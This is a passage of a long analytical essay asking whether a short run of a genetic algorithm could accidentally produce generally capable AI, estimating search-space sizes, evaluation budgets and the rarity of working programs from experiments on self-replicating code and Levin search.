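# Could capable AI emerge by accident from a short run of a genetic algorithm?

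## The question and the argument from the size of the search space

A genetic algorithm searches for solutions by imitating natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and makes new candidates by copying and varying those that scored well. Engineers have used the method to design radio antennas, electrical circuits and lenses. When the candidates are computer programs, the method is called genetic programming. Biological evolution also searches by variation and selection, and it produced human intelligence although nothing was aiming at intelligence. Could a genetic algorithm, left running on an ordinary task for a night or a week, also produce a generally capable AI by accident?

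The usual answer is no, because there are far too many possible programs for a short search to find a capable AI among them. That may well be right, but the argument combines several claims, some of which could be false even if the others are true.

### How a genetic algorithm works

Imagine a machine with one register, a storage cell that holds a single number. The register starts with the input, x. The machine has four instructions: ADD x, MUL x (multiply by x), ADD 1 and SUB 1 (subtract 1). A program is a list of three instructions, which the machine runs in order, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible programs. Suppose a programmer wants one that computes x² + x + 1 but does not know how to write it.

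The run begins with a population, here four programs drawn at random. It also needs a fitness function, which scores each program. This one runs the program on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, for which the right answers are 1, 3, 7 and 13, and adds up the errors, so a lower score is better.

| Program | How it arose | What it computes | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADD 1, ADD x, ADD 1 | random | 2x + 2 | 8 |
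| MUL x, ADD 1, SUB 1 | random | x² | 10 |
| MUL x, MUL x, ADD 1 | random | x³ + 1 | 18 |
| SUB 1, SUB 1, ADD x | random | 2x − 2 | 20 |
| MUL x, ADD 1, ADD 1 | mutation | x² + 2 | 4 |
| ADD 1, ADD 1, SUB 1 | crossover | x + 1 | 14 |
| MUL x, ADD x, ADD 1 | crossover | x² + x + 1 | 0 |

The algorithm then selects parents at random, favouring programs with low errors. Weak programs can still be picked, which stops one early leader from filling the population with its copies. Suppose the first two programs in the table become parents. Mutation randomly changes the last instruction of the second program from SUB 1 to ADD 1, and its error falls from 10 to 4. Crossover cuts both parents after the first instruction and swaps the tails. One child is worse than either parent, but the other computes x² + x + 1 exactly, so the run stops. Otherwise, the new programs would have become the next generation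 and the cycle would have started again.

The procedure ran programs and compared their scores, without using any algebra. It succeeded because the scores gave partial credit. The program that computes x² is wrong, but it is less wrong than the one that computes x³ + 1, and it contains an instruction needed in the correct program. If the fitness function had given one point to a perfect program and zero to any other, all four original programs would have tied, and the algorithm would have had to choose among them at random.

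Most runs go less smoothly than this one, and most problems are harder. Three of the 64 programs compute the target, so a blind search, which draws candidates at random and ignores earlier scores, would need about 21 tries on average. The run in the table made seven evaluations, where an evaluation is one test of one candidate. Practitioners more often use populations of hundreds or thousands of programs for ten to fifty generations. A run with 500 programs and 50 generations makes 25,000 evaluations. Practitioners also usually choose a small set of instructions suited to the task rather than a general-purpose programming language, and that choice limits which programs the search can produce. The toy machine above, for example, can only compute polynomials, however long it runs.

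Many genetic algorithms do not evolve programs. For the same task, a programmer could fix the formula ax² + bx + c in advance and evolve only the numbers a, b and c. Genetic programming evolves the form of the answer as well. Koza and Poli, two researchers who helped to develop it, describe it as an extension of the genetic algorithm that breeds a population of computer programs. The difference matters here because a list of numbers that describes an antenna can only describe an antenna. Neural networks are the one large exception. A long enough list of a network's weights, the strengths of its connections, can encode a very wide range of behaviour, and the capable AI systems of 2026 are lists of this kind.

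### What would count as an accident

Capable AI here means a program that can learn and solve problems across many fields at about human level or above. A program that beats everyone at chess but does nothing else doesn't qualify. Its emergence is accidental if the people running the algorithm neither aimed for it nor thought it likely. A short run lasts from hours to weeks, on anything from a laptop to a large cluster. The largest clusters do more arithmetic in a second than a laptop does in weeks, so a claim about short runs means little unless it specifies the machine.

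A student might leave a laptop running overnight to evolve a program that plays Snake. If the run produced a capable AI by morning, it would have done so entirely by accident and with relatively few evaluations.

A haulage company might use a week of cluster time to evolve rules for scheduling its lorries. The run would still be short and its aim ordinary, so any capable AI that emerged would again be an accident. But in 2026 the company's engineers could fill the starting population with copies of an existing AI model instead of random code. Capable AI would then have emerged only if the model was not already capable and became so during the run. The starting material therefore has to be recorded along with the hardware.

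If a project sets out to evolve intelligence, its success would not be an accident, even if it came ten years before its staff thought possible. In May 2001, Eugene Leitl described a scenario on a mailing list in which somebody breeds an AI core by machine evolution and releases it, deliberately or accidentally. Only the release could be an accident in that scenario. Anders Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, asked why the jump in ability should be sudden. Deliberate projects are still relevant evidence, because if a run fails even when its designers reward intelligence at every step, success without such rewards looks less likely.

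### Where the doubt comes from

Eric Holloway told Mind Matters (2020) that evolutionary algorithms can help to tune parameters, but that the search space is "just too large" for randomised search to find brand new solutions. Mind Matters belongs to an institute that promotes intelligent design, and people have used the same argument against biological evolution. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy draws a similar conclusion from the field's record. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Can Computers Evolve to Program Themselves Without Programmers?* (2020), he finds no success at all in evolving nontrivial software from scratch without human help, and attributes most of the field's improvement to larger computers searching more of the space, much as a random search would.

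People who work on AI safety make a version of this argument that is more about speed than size. *evolution is dumb and slow right*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes it to the writer's friends in technical safety. They argue that natural selection took some four billion years to produce a species as clever as ours, and that anyone optimising on a computer has better algorithms available. The post accepts both points but objects that evolution is a physical process and is not confined to code inside a machine. That is true of evolution in general, but not of a genetic algorithm.

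The fullest early statement of the argument is *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. It begins with hens. Breeders who wanted more eggs bred from the hens that laid the most, which also favoured dominant birds that did well at the expense of their neighbours. Farms then had to clip the hens' beaks or cage them singly to stop them pecking one another to death. When researchers bred from the best groups of hens instead of the best individuals, average survival rose from 160 days to 348 in six generations, and egg mass per bird rose from 5.3 to 13.3 kilograms. (A commenter objects that the experimenters designed the study to bring out this effect, and that breeding from the best individuals reliably raises yields in most crops and livestock.) A few generations of selection can therefore have large effects, including ones the breeder did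 not want, but here they changed how well hens did something that hens already do.

Yudkowsky then turns to people who see a butterfly, credit it to "evolution", and assume that any process called evolution will make butterflies. Selecting the top tenth for ten generations does not match the selection pressure of 3.85 billion years, and nobody should expect a run of 20 generations to produce anything like a butterfly. Yudkowsky allows that simulated evolution sometimes competes with human designers when a design has 57 elements or must meet 57 criteria. Beyond that, evolutionary algorithms run into "the same exponential explosion that consumes the rest of AI". If each of 57 elements can take two forms, there are 2^57 possible designs, or about 1.4 × 10^17, and each further element doubles the number.

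I̶t̶ is easy to agree with the warning and still find the argument loose.

Twenty generations can't be compared directly with 3.85 billion years, because a computer can run a generation in seconds. The relevant comparison is how many candidates a run tests and what it rewards in them. The figure of 57 is rhetorical and not a measured limit. Combinatorial explosion also hasn't stopped progress in the rest of AI, where developers now find the weights of large neural networks by searching spaces far larger than 2^57.

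An evolutionary biologist made a sharper objection in the comments on *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You*. The biologist writes that life took most of its 3.85 billion years to evolve multicellularity mainly because nothing selected for it during most of that time. Under strong selection, primitive multicellularity evolves quickly in the laboratory. The biologist cites a 1998 experiment in which a single-celled predator that swallows its prey whole gave an advantage to prey living in colonies. If this is right, the time a trait took to appear is a poor guide to how hard it is to evolve, since for much of that time there may have been no selection for it. However, cells that stick together are a much smaller achievement than a brain, and the speed depends on selection for the trait in question, which an accidental run would seem to lack.

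Other commenters took up that last point. One worried about publicising the "destructive potential" of genetic algorithms. Another replied that the frightening outcomes are too unlikely, because anyone who wanted one would need massive resources to create an environment that selected for the right traits.

A third comment, on breeding bacteria with a high mutation rate, happens to show how a trait can spread without any test for it. The microbiologist starts with about a hundred billion cells that lack four abilities: growing without the amino acid threonine, growing without isoleucine and valine, surviving penicillin, and surviving rifampicin. Each of four rounds of selection then spares only cells that have gained one of these abilities. Fast mutators begin at about one cell in a hundred million. They are more likely than other cells to gain the mutation a round selects for, so they make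 up about one in a million after the first round and are common by the fourth, although no round measures the mutation rate. General problem-solving ability might spread through a population of programs in the same way, if it helped with enough different tests. But the fast mutators were in the flask from the start, so selection only had to make them more common, not create them.

### The argument in five premises

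Put together, these doubts make an argument with five premises:

1. Program space, the set of all programs that a given language and length limit allow, is vast, and a short run samples very little of it.
2. Capable programs are extremely rare in that space.
3. Selection cannot make up for this rarity within a short run.
4. The one known success of variation and selection in producing general intelligence, biological evolution, took an enormous amount of computation.
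5. Nothing in an ordinary run selects for general intelligence.

The conclusion is that a short run of a genetic algorithm will almost certainly not produce capable AI by accident.

The size of the search space contributes least to the argument, although it is the premise people mention most. A vast space leaves room for capable AIs to be a tiny fraction of all programs, but its size doesn't guarantee that they are. The expected number of successes in a blind search is this fraction, called the density, multiplied by the number of evaluations. If one program in a hundred were a capable AI, a run of 25,000 random evaluations would find about 250 of them, however large the space.

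Even if capable systems make up a tiny fraction of the search space, that rules out only blind search. An article in Quanta Magazine describes how critics have applied the size argument to biology, claiming that there are so many possible genetic sequences that random mutation could not have found a working one in billions of years. The argument fails because natural selection did not test sequences at random. Gradient descent, the method behind today's AI, also avoids having to search its whole space. Elmore explains in *AI is found, not designed* that developers cannot test every setting of a network's parameters, so they repeatedly estimate which small change would improve the fit to the data and make that change.

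The conclusion therefore follows only from rarity (2) and the weakness of selection (3) together. The large amount of resources biological evolution used (4) is rather indirect evidence that selection is weak, since it comes from a single history in which, if the biologist is right, evolution was idle much of the time. If evolution had used few resources, the case would be weaker but not refuted.

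The absence of selection for intelligence (5) gives a second reason to think an accident unlikely. Suppose selection is strong enough that a project rewarding each step towards intelligence could get there in a month. The haulage company would still be scoring lorry schedules. If those scores give no credit for steps towards general intelligence, the run is a blind search for it, and the rarity of capable programs is enough to make success unlikely. Anyone who thinks an accident likely has to show either that capable programs are not so rare, or that selection is powerful and ordinary tasks reward general intelligence without anyone intending it.

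How rare capable programs are also depends on where the search begins. A run that starts from a trained neural network samples networks similar to it, and capable programs may be far more common among those than in random code. A density measured over random code is therefore little help in estimating such a run's chance of success.

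## How large program space is and how much of it a short run can test

The argument's first premise is that program space is vast and that a short run samples very little of it. Both claims can be checked with arithmetic.

### Counting programs

If a language has k instructions, there are k^L programs of length L, because each of the L places can hold any of the k instructions. The toy machine had four instructions and three places, which allowed 64 programs. With ten instructions and a length of 100, which is still very short for a program, there are 10^100. Including shorter programs hardly changes the total, because nine out of ten programs with up to 100 instructions have exactly 100.

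The same calculation works for programs written in bytes. A byte can take 256 values, so there are 256^64, or about 10^154, possible programs of 64 bytes, which is about the length of one printed line of text.

### Counting evaluations

The number of evaluations in a run is a product of three numbers:

evaluations = tests per second per core × cores × seconds

The number of candidates a core (one of the processing units in a computer's chip) can test each second depends on the task. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), a search for machine-learning algorithms, tested between 2,000 and 10,000 candidates a second on each core. The higher figure is reasonable for a fast run.

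At that speed, a laptop with eight cores tests 80,000 programs a second, or about 3.5 × 10^9 in a twelve-hour overnight run. A cluster of 10,000 cores tests 100 million a second, or about 4 × 10^13 in five days.

Both numbers are tiny compared with 10^100. The cluster tests about one program in 2 × 10^86, and running it for ten years instead of five days would raise that only to one in 3 × 10^83.

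### Why the fraction tested is the wrong measure

A blind search's chance of success depends on the density p and the number of evaluations N, not on the fraction of the space it covers. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) defines density formally: take every program up to a given length, run each one without any input, and divide the number whose output falls in the wanted set by the number of programs. A program drawn at random from that collection does the job with probability p and fails with probability 1 − p. All of N independent draws fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

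1 − (1 − p)^N

When Np is much smaller than 1, the chance of success is very nearly Np. Suppose one program in a trillion does the job. For the laptop, Np is then about 0.0035, or one chance in 290. For the cluster, Np is about 43, so the approximation no longer applies and success is practically certain. (At Np = 1, the chance is about 63%.) The number of possible programs is not in the formula, so it can affect the result only by changing p.

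A larger program space can have a lower, higher or similar density of correct programs. Lengthening programs on the toy machine from three instructions to five multiplies their number by sixteen, from 64 to 1,024. The number that compute x² + x + 1 rises from 3 to 25, so the density falls only by about half.

In real programming tasks, enlarging the program space can lower or raise the density of correct programs. Stimpson (2011), in *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, generated random programs and counted how many could sort lists of numbers. In the simplest of Stimpson's languages, raising the number of variables from 2 to 20 cut the density of programs that could sort about 600-fold, while lengthening the programs from 3 statements to 20 made it more than six times as high.

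The share of programs that do a given task can also level off as programs get longer. In *Boolean Functions Fitness Spaces*, Langdon and Poli (1998) studied logical formulas with three true-or-false inputs, which can compute 256 different functions. They checked every formula at the shortest lengths and ten million random ones at each longer length. Above the minimum length needed to compute a function, the share of formulas that computed it rose quickly and then hardly changed with length, even though the number of formulas grew exponentially. They had seen the same pattern in a task about steering a simulated ant, but they warned that a few hundred examples don't prove a general rule.

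Langdon later proved a similar result for programs that are lists of instructions. Most long random programs of this kind give the same output whatever their input. This happens because random instructions keep overwriting what the program has read, and the lost information can't be recovered. The proportion of programs that do a useful job may therefore settle at a very low level, but it doesn't shrink towards zero merely because the space keeps growing.

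### Rarity in bits

Densities this small are easier to compare as powers of two. If a fraction p of programs does a job, the job's rarity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p. A job that one program in a million does has a rarity of 19.9 bits, an example from *How to measure optimisation power*. Yudkowsky proposed this measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) to express how unlikely a random draw is to do as well as a mind or other optimising process. Biology has a similar measure called functional information, which *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* credits to Szostak and coworkers.

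Blind search needs about 2^b evaluations to find a program for a job with a rarity of b bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of evaluations needed. The laptop's 3.5 × 10^9 evaluations are enough for about 32 bits, and the cluster's 4 × 10^13 are enough for about 45. The cluster makes 12,500 times as many evaluations as the laptop but gains fewer than 14 bits. Ten years on the cluster would reach about 55 bits, and ten years on a thousand such clusters about 65. A job of 100 bits would take roughly 3 × 10^16 five-day cluster runs.

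The size of program space limits how rare a job can be. If exactly one of the 10^100 programs does a job, that job's rarity is 332 bits. For 64-byte programs, the maximum is 512 bits. These are worst cases, and the number of programs doesn't show how far below them a given job falls.

Programs that pass a test can be much more common than programs with the ability it is meant to detect, because a random guess at a yes-or-no answer, which is one bit, is right half the time. According to *The Distribution of Reversible Functions is Normal* (2018), a large random circuit's chance of passing an incomplete test depends on how many bits of output the test checks. If a fitness function checks 30 yes-or-no answers, about one such circuit in a billion passes. The laptop would find three or four of these overnight, but they would probably be lucky guessers that fail on further questions.

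### Why programs are not equally spread over behaviours

Different programs can behave the same way, so having only a handful of good behaviours among 10^100 programs doesn't mean that the density of good programs is about 10^−100. The toy machine's 64 programs, for example, compute only 32 different functions, with six programs computing 2x and one computing x⁴.

A larger example comes from Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. With two symbols and five internal states, the table has ten entries with 21 possibilities each, which makes 21^10, or about 16.7 trillion, machines. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, had to establish which of these machines eventually stop. Many differ only in the names of their states or in table entries that they never use. Removing such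 duplicates and some machines that obviously run for ever left 181,385,789, about one in 92,000. At 80,000 tests a second, a laptop would need more than six years to test all the machines and 38 minutes to test those that remained.

Duplicates matter to a blind search because some behaviours have many more copies than others. For example, one five-state machine uses a single entry of its table and moves along the tape for ever. The other nine entries can be anything, so this one behaviour takes up a twenty-first of the space. Duplicates would not help the search if every program had ten copies, because the density would stay the same.

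In the same way, if a job needs 13 particular instructions at the start of a 100-instruction program, and the program can stop after them, the other 87 can be anything. With ten instructions to choose from, the density of successful programs is at least 10^−13, so the cluster would find about four on average. The laptop could find a program that needs nine particular instructions. The total length of 100 doesn't affect either figure.

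Inert code has a similar effect. An ADD 1 immediately followed by a SUB 1 changes nothing, and neither does an instruction that stores a number the program never reads. A program with inert code behaves the same as a shorter program without it. Real and colleagues made their search about four times faster by recognising candidates that behaved identically and reusing their scores.

### The choice of language

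The density of a job also depends on the language. Stimpson measured this for sorting with three sets of statements, using two variables in each case. The first had a ready-made loop and a statement that compared two numbers and swapped them if necessary, and about one random program in 760 worked. In the second, a program had to build its loops from jumps and counters, and the figure was one in 390,000. The third also split comparing from swapping, and the figure was one in 31 million. The job was the same throughout, but its rarity went from about 10 bits to 19 and then 25. (The programs were also of different lengths: 5, 25 and 30 statements.)

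A richer language can raise the density of solutions even though it makes the space larger. Langdon and Poli looked for formulas that report whether an even number of six inputs are true. Using only the operations AND, OR, NAND and NOR, they sampled ten million random formulas at each length, and none was right in more than 37 of the 64 possible cases. A constant answer is right in 32. They then added XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There were now many more formulas of each length, and the random samples included perfect ones.

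An extreme case shows how much a language can contain. If the toy machine had a fifth instruction that started an existing AI model, the number of programs would rise from 64 to 125, and 61 of them would include the new instruction. The chance that a randomly chosen program produces capable AI would rise from zero to nearly one half, but only because somebody had already built the model.

Even within one language, the density depends on how a search draws its programs. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, drew random 64-byte programs until they found one that could copy itself. Changing only how often each byte appeared cut the average search from 29 million programs to 94,000, though the space of 10^154 possible programs stayed the same.

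Rarity also depends on what the search draws. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader imagines having to produce ten million bits that are all the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible outputs qualify, so the rarity is 9,999,999 bits and a search through random outputs would never succeed. But a few lines of code can print either one, so a search through short programs would find an answer far sooner. Anyone estimating how rare capable AI is therefore has to specify what the search draws, in which language, and with what probabilities.

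### Slower tests

The budgets of 32 and 45 bits assume 10,000 tests a second, which is possible only for tiny programs on tiny tasks. Real and colleagues reached such speeds by using very small tasks and abandoning poor candidates early. At that rate, a core that performs ten billion arithmetic operations a second can spend only a million on each test. A neural network with a billion weights needs about two billion operations to process a single word, roughly 2,000 times as many as one test allows.

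If each test takes a second, as a game of Snake or a rough simulation of a day's lorry deliveries might, the laptop can run only a ten-thousandth as many tests, a loss of a little over 13 bits. A test closer to one of general ability might give each candidate an hour to study an unfamiliar subject before answering questions about it. The laptop could then run only 96 tests in a night.

| Time per test | Laptop, 8 cores, 12 hours | Cluster, 10,000 cores, 5 days |
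|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 second | 3.5 × 10^9 (32 bits) | 4 × 10^13 (45 bits) |
| 1 second | 350,000 (18 bits) | 4 × 10^9 (32 bits) |
| 1 hour | 96 (7 bits) | 1.2 million (20 bits) |

If each test takes one second, the whole cluster can search no more of program space than the laptop can with fast tests. But a run with fast tests might discard a program that could master a language in an hour, because it had done nothing useful in its first ten-thousandth of a second.

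Premise 1 is true because, with either kind of test, the run leaves almost all of program space untested. But it would also be true if capable programs were as common as the rarest of Stimpson's sorting programs, and the laptop, at its fastest, would then draw about a hundred of them in a night. The premise therefore can't show whether a short run is likely to find a capable program without at least a rough estimate of how common such programs are.

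## How rare working programs are

Blind search sometimes finds lifelike programs. The best-studied example is a program that copies itself. Self-copying had to exist before biological evolution could start.

### Self-copying programs in random bytes

BFF is a system in which short programs run in pairs and rewrite each other, with no fitness function. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled it with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the others do nothing. The instructions move two pointers along the program, add or subtract 1 from a byte, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and mark the start and end of a loop. Code and data occupy the same bytes, so a running program can change itself.

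In each round the system pairs programs at random, joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes, runs the string for a limited number of steps and cuts it back into two halves. If a program happens to write a copy of itself over its partner, the next round starts with two such programs, and their copies can fill the whole population. This happened within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. One replicator was a loop that copied itself backwards, one byte at a time, which worked because its code was a palindrome.

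Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and one another, not because random bytes happened to form one. When they stopped the runs after 128 rounds, copies had taken over in only 3 of 1,000, so few populations can have contained a successful replicator from the start. But they could only detect takeovers, so they would have missed a replicator that appeared and died out. When they planted a working replicator in a random population, it took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time.

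In July 2026 Knierim and colleagues, a Google team that included two members of the 2024 team, published a study based on a test that recognises a single replicator. The test runs a candidate next to random bytes, then runs whatever the candidate wrote over them next to fresh random bytes, and so on for five generations. It repeats this chain several times, and the candidate passes if the results agree on at least 48 of the 64 bytes. The test let the team count how many programs each method went through, on average, before it produced a replicator.

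| Where the programs came from | Programs tested per replicator | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 2.9 × 10^7 | 24.8 |
| The BFF population, with pairing | 5 × 10^6 | 22.3 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that BFF writes them | 1.7 × 10^6 | 20.7 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 4.5 × 10^5 | 18.8 |
| The same, with the value 64 counted as an instruction | 9.4 × 10^4 | 16.5 |

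(The figure for the BFF population is not a true density, because its programs descend from one another.)

If all byte values are equally likely, self-copying has a rarity of about 25 bits, far below the maximum of 512 for programs of this length. About 5 × 10^146 of the 10^154 possible programs can copy themselves. The copying code can be as short as four bytes, and most of the other bytes can be almost anything. A laptop testing 80,000 programs a second would find a replicator in about six minutes. Even if each test took a hundred times as long, the search would take about ten hours.

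The BFF population needed fewer programs than uniform random bytes did, so pairing helps, but choosing the bytes better helps more. In the 2024 version of the language, a uniformly random program contains two or three instructions on average, while one in which half the bytes are instructions contains 32. The value 64 is useful because it can set the two pointers one program length apart, so each byte is copied to the right place.

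Knierim and colleagues also tried changing a few bytes at a time instead of drawing whole new programs. When they changed one byte in 200 at each step, it took 950 million programs to get a replicator with uniform bytes and 1.9 million with the best mixture. Both figures are much higher than for whole new programs, because each program is nearly the same as the one before it. Small mutations therefore give no advantage without selection.

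In another experiment, the team stopped programs from building long copied sequences out of shorter ones. Replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over. They need the pairing to spread, but chance alone is enough to find one. (In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), replicators also came to solve algebra tasks, but there the system favoured programs that solved them.)

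Other languages gave very different results in the 2024 experiments. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself into the neighbouring program, and copies took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. SUBLEQ has only one instruction, and the shortest replicator the team managed to write was 60 bytes long. A variant of SUBLEQ allowed one of 25 bytes. No replicator arose in either language in billions of executions, although those the team planted spread quickly. If only one exact 25-byte program would work, the rarity would be 200 bits, but the experiment shows only that it is probably above about 30.

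### An exact count

Researchers can check every possible program when the programs are very short. Avida is a system in which programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Its users normally start it with a replicator written by hand, because they assumed that chance would never produce one. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption on all programs of eight instructions. Avida has 26 instructions, so there are 26^8 such programs, or about 209 billion. Of these, 914 could copy themselves, or one in 228 million (a rarity of 27.8 bits). None of the 8 billion programs with seven instructions could.

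Avida's language makes self-replication easier by providing ready-made instructions for reserving memory for the offspring, copying an instruction and splitting off the offspring. All 914 replicators use all three.

When C G and colleagues let the descendants of each of the 914 replicators evolve, only those from one of two families gained new abilities, in this case simple logical operations. About three quarters of the replicators belong to that family, so finding one of them by chance would take less than half a bit more luck than finding any replicator.

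Replicators were no rarer among longer programs. *From Entropy to Information* (Adami and LaBar, 2015) reports 58 replicators among a billion random Avida programs of 15 instructions, 106 among a billion of 30 instructions, and 17 among 300 million of 100 instructions. The rarities are about 24, 23 and 24 bits. The number of possible programs grows from about 10^11 at eight instructions to more than 10^141 at 100, but the rarity of replicators stays within a range of five bits.

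Avida's standard handwritten replicator has 15 instructions, and about one in 17 million programs of that length is a replicator. A thousand processors, each testing a million programs a second, would find one in a fraction of a second. If the handwritten program were the only replicator of that length, the same machines would need about 50,000 years to find it.

### Description length

A program's rarity depends on how much of it has to be right. Adami and LaBar imagine a string of letters that can copy itself if and only if it contains the word "origins". Seven random letters spell the word about once in 8 billion tries, a rarity of 33 bits. In a string of 1,000 letters, the other 993 can be anything and the word can start in any of 994 places, so the rarity is only about 23 bits.

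Extra length can also make working programs rarer, because a longer program has more places where a single stray instruction could stop it from working. Adami and LaBar suggest this as a reason why replicators were slightly rarer at 100 instructions than at 30.

If a job needs n particular bits, programs that do it have a rarity of n bits, or less if different bits would also work. Each known program for a job therefore gives an upper bound on how rare such programs are.

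*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) defines the complexity K of an object as the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A general-purpose computer running random bits as its program outputs the object with a probability of roughly 2^−K. Switching to another computer changes K by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as the program needed to make one computer imitate the other.

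K also can't be computed in general. Finding a shorter program lowers the estimate, but no general method can rule out a still shorter one. Bounds on the rarity of intelligence have the same weakness, because a new design can lower them, but failing to find one does little to show that none exists.

### Levin search and running time

A short program can take a very long time to run. This creates a problem for blind search, which doesn't know how long to wait for each candidate. Levin search, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, deals with it by giving more time to shorter programs. It sets a time limit T and runs each program of l bits for up to T/2^l steps, including the time needed to check its answer. If none succeeds, it doubles T and starts again. A program that needs t steps gets enough time once T reaches 2^l × t, so the total cost, apart from a small factor, is

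cost ≈ 2^l × t

Finding a 30-bit program that needs a million steps to run takes about 10^15 steps, or twelve days on a processor core that performs a billion steps a second. Doubling the program's running time lengthens the search as much as adding one bit to the program.

Levin search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest program for the problem. That constant is about 2^l, where l is the length of the fastest program in bits, and *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) cites this constant as the reason the method has limited practical use.

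Search can still find impressive programs if they are short enough. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber extended Levin search to reuse earlier solutions and ran it for four days on a 1.5 GHz personal computer. One task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of discs must be moved from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. After testing tens of billions of partial programs, the search found a ten-instruction program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs, including 30, which takes more than a billion moves.

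Schmidhuber helped the search by giving it an instruction that moves a disc, making some useful instructions more likely, and first having it solve a simpler task that needed the same kind of recursion (a procedure that calls itself). Solving the simpler task first reduced the rarity of the Hanoi program from about 44 bits to about 33 bits. Without that step, the search would have taken several years.

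Schmidhuber also estimated that in one minute of such a search, a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the highest speed physics allows, might find a 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps, but that it would not find a 300-bit program of the same kind for centuries. Three hundred bits is less than 38 bytes, or about half a line of text. If capable AI needs more correct bits than that, better hardware will not make blind search work.

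### How many bits intelligence might take

The human genome gives a loose upper bound on the information needed to specify a brain that can learn physics. It has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, which makes about 6 × 10^9 bits. Adami and LaBar assume that about 8% of the genome is functional, which leaves about half a billion bits, and many of those are needed for other organs or for keeping cells alive.

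The number of evaluations a blind search would need to find half a billion correct bits has 150 million digits. But intelligence could be far less rare than this implies, since many other genomes would also produce intelligent animals and much simpler designs may exist. The bound is also strictly about genomes, not computer programs. A genome needs a living cell to read it, a mother to carry the child, and years of care and teaching. A program built on the same plan would have to replace all of these.

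Today's AI systems give another bound. A network with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, more than the genome. But a training program computed those weights from data, and training programs can be short. *The code for AGI will be simple* (Clark, 2022) quotes the programmer John Carmack, who expected the code for artificial general intelligence to take tens of thousands of lines rather than millions. At 30 characters a line, 10,000 lines come to 2.4 million bits.

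A much shorter example is Karpathy's *microgpt* (February 2026), 200 lines of Python that train a small language model of the same general type as the one behind ChatGPT. Using a list of 32,000 names, the program repeatedly predicts the next letter of a name, calculates how each of the model's 4,192 parameters affected the error, and adjusts them all slightly. The average error falls from about 3.3, the level of random guessing among 27 symbols, to about 2.37 after 1,000 steps. The model then generates new names such as "kamon" and "vialan".

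Karpathy writes that the file contains the full algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency". If its lines average 40 characters, the file is about 64,000 bits long, and compression might reduce that to about 16,000. On this view, the description of a general learner could be hundreds of thousands of times shorter than the genome.

### What the short code leaves out

The 200 lines rely heavily on Python itself. According to *microgpt demystifying llms*, the file imports only three of Python's standard modules, but the language already provides lists, loops and arithmetic with decimals. A run that evolves bare machine instructions would have to find substitutes for these unless its operators supplied them.

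The count also excludes the data. A list of 32,000 names takes up roughly 1.8 million bits, nearly thirty times as much as the code, and a model with broad abilities learns from trillions of words. A search doesn't have to discover those words if a program can read them, and on a computer connected to the internet, a few instructions might be enough to fetch them. But a run that evolves lorry schedules on an isolated machine has no such text to learn from.

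The largest omission is computation. The model that invents names has 4,192 parameters, while Karpathy puts modern language models at hundreds of billions, and training one of those takes thousands of processors months. Calling the extra computation "efficiency" is fair when describing the algorithm, but not when estimating what a short run could find. Levin search, for example, is a short program that, given unlimited time, can solve any problem that has a solution a computer can check. Nobody would call it a capable AI, because it would take longer than the age of the universe to solve almost every interesting problem.

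Mathematics also limits how general a short learner can be. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2018) considers programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next symbol. For any such predictor, a slightly longer program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction, producing a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every symbol. A predictor able to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of at least about n bits itself.

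This doesn't rule out a short capable AI, because people can't learn every sequence either. Legg also notes that very simple predictors can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts zero will eventually be right about any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however irregular its beginning. A short learner could likewise handle the regularities of the real world well but fail on sequences designed to defeat it. The theorem can't be used to estimate how many bits such a learner would need.

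### The cost of testing a learner

A search also has to recognise the right program when it finds it. Levin search relies on fast checking, and the time spent checking counts towards the total computing time. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) explains that if the task involves chance, this total includes running each candidate several times to establish that it solves the task.

The problem is worse for programs that learn. Before training, Karpathy's model predicts letters no better than random guessing, so a quick test would reject it. Training it takes about a minute on a laptop. At a minute per candidate, the eight-core laptop can test 5,760 candidates in a night, and the cluster can test 72 million in five days. That is enough to find programs with rarities of about 12 and 26 bits, compared with 32 and 45 bits when each test takes a ten-thousandth of a second.

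Stopping early when a candidate makes no progress would save much of this time. But early progress is poor evidence of general ability, because a program that only counts which letters tend to follow which would also improve quickly at predicting names. Showing that a candidate can learn many different fields might take a full training run, with thousands of processors working for months. A short run of the genetic algorithm could not complete even one. A program with the knowledge already built in would pass a quick test, but that knowledge would make the program longer.

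### Where premise 2 stands

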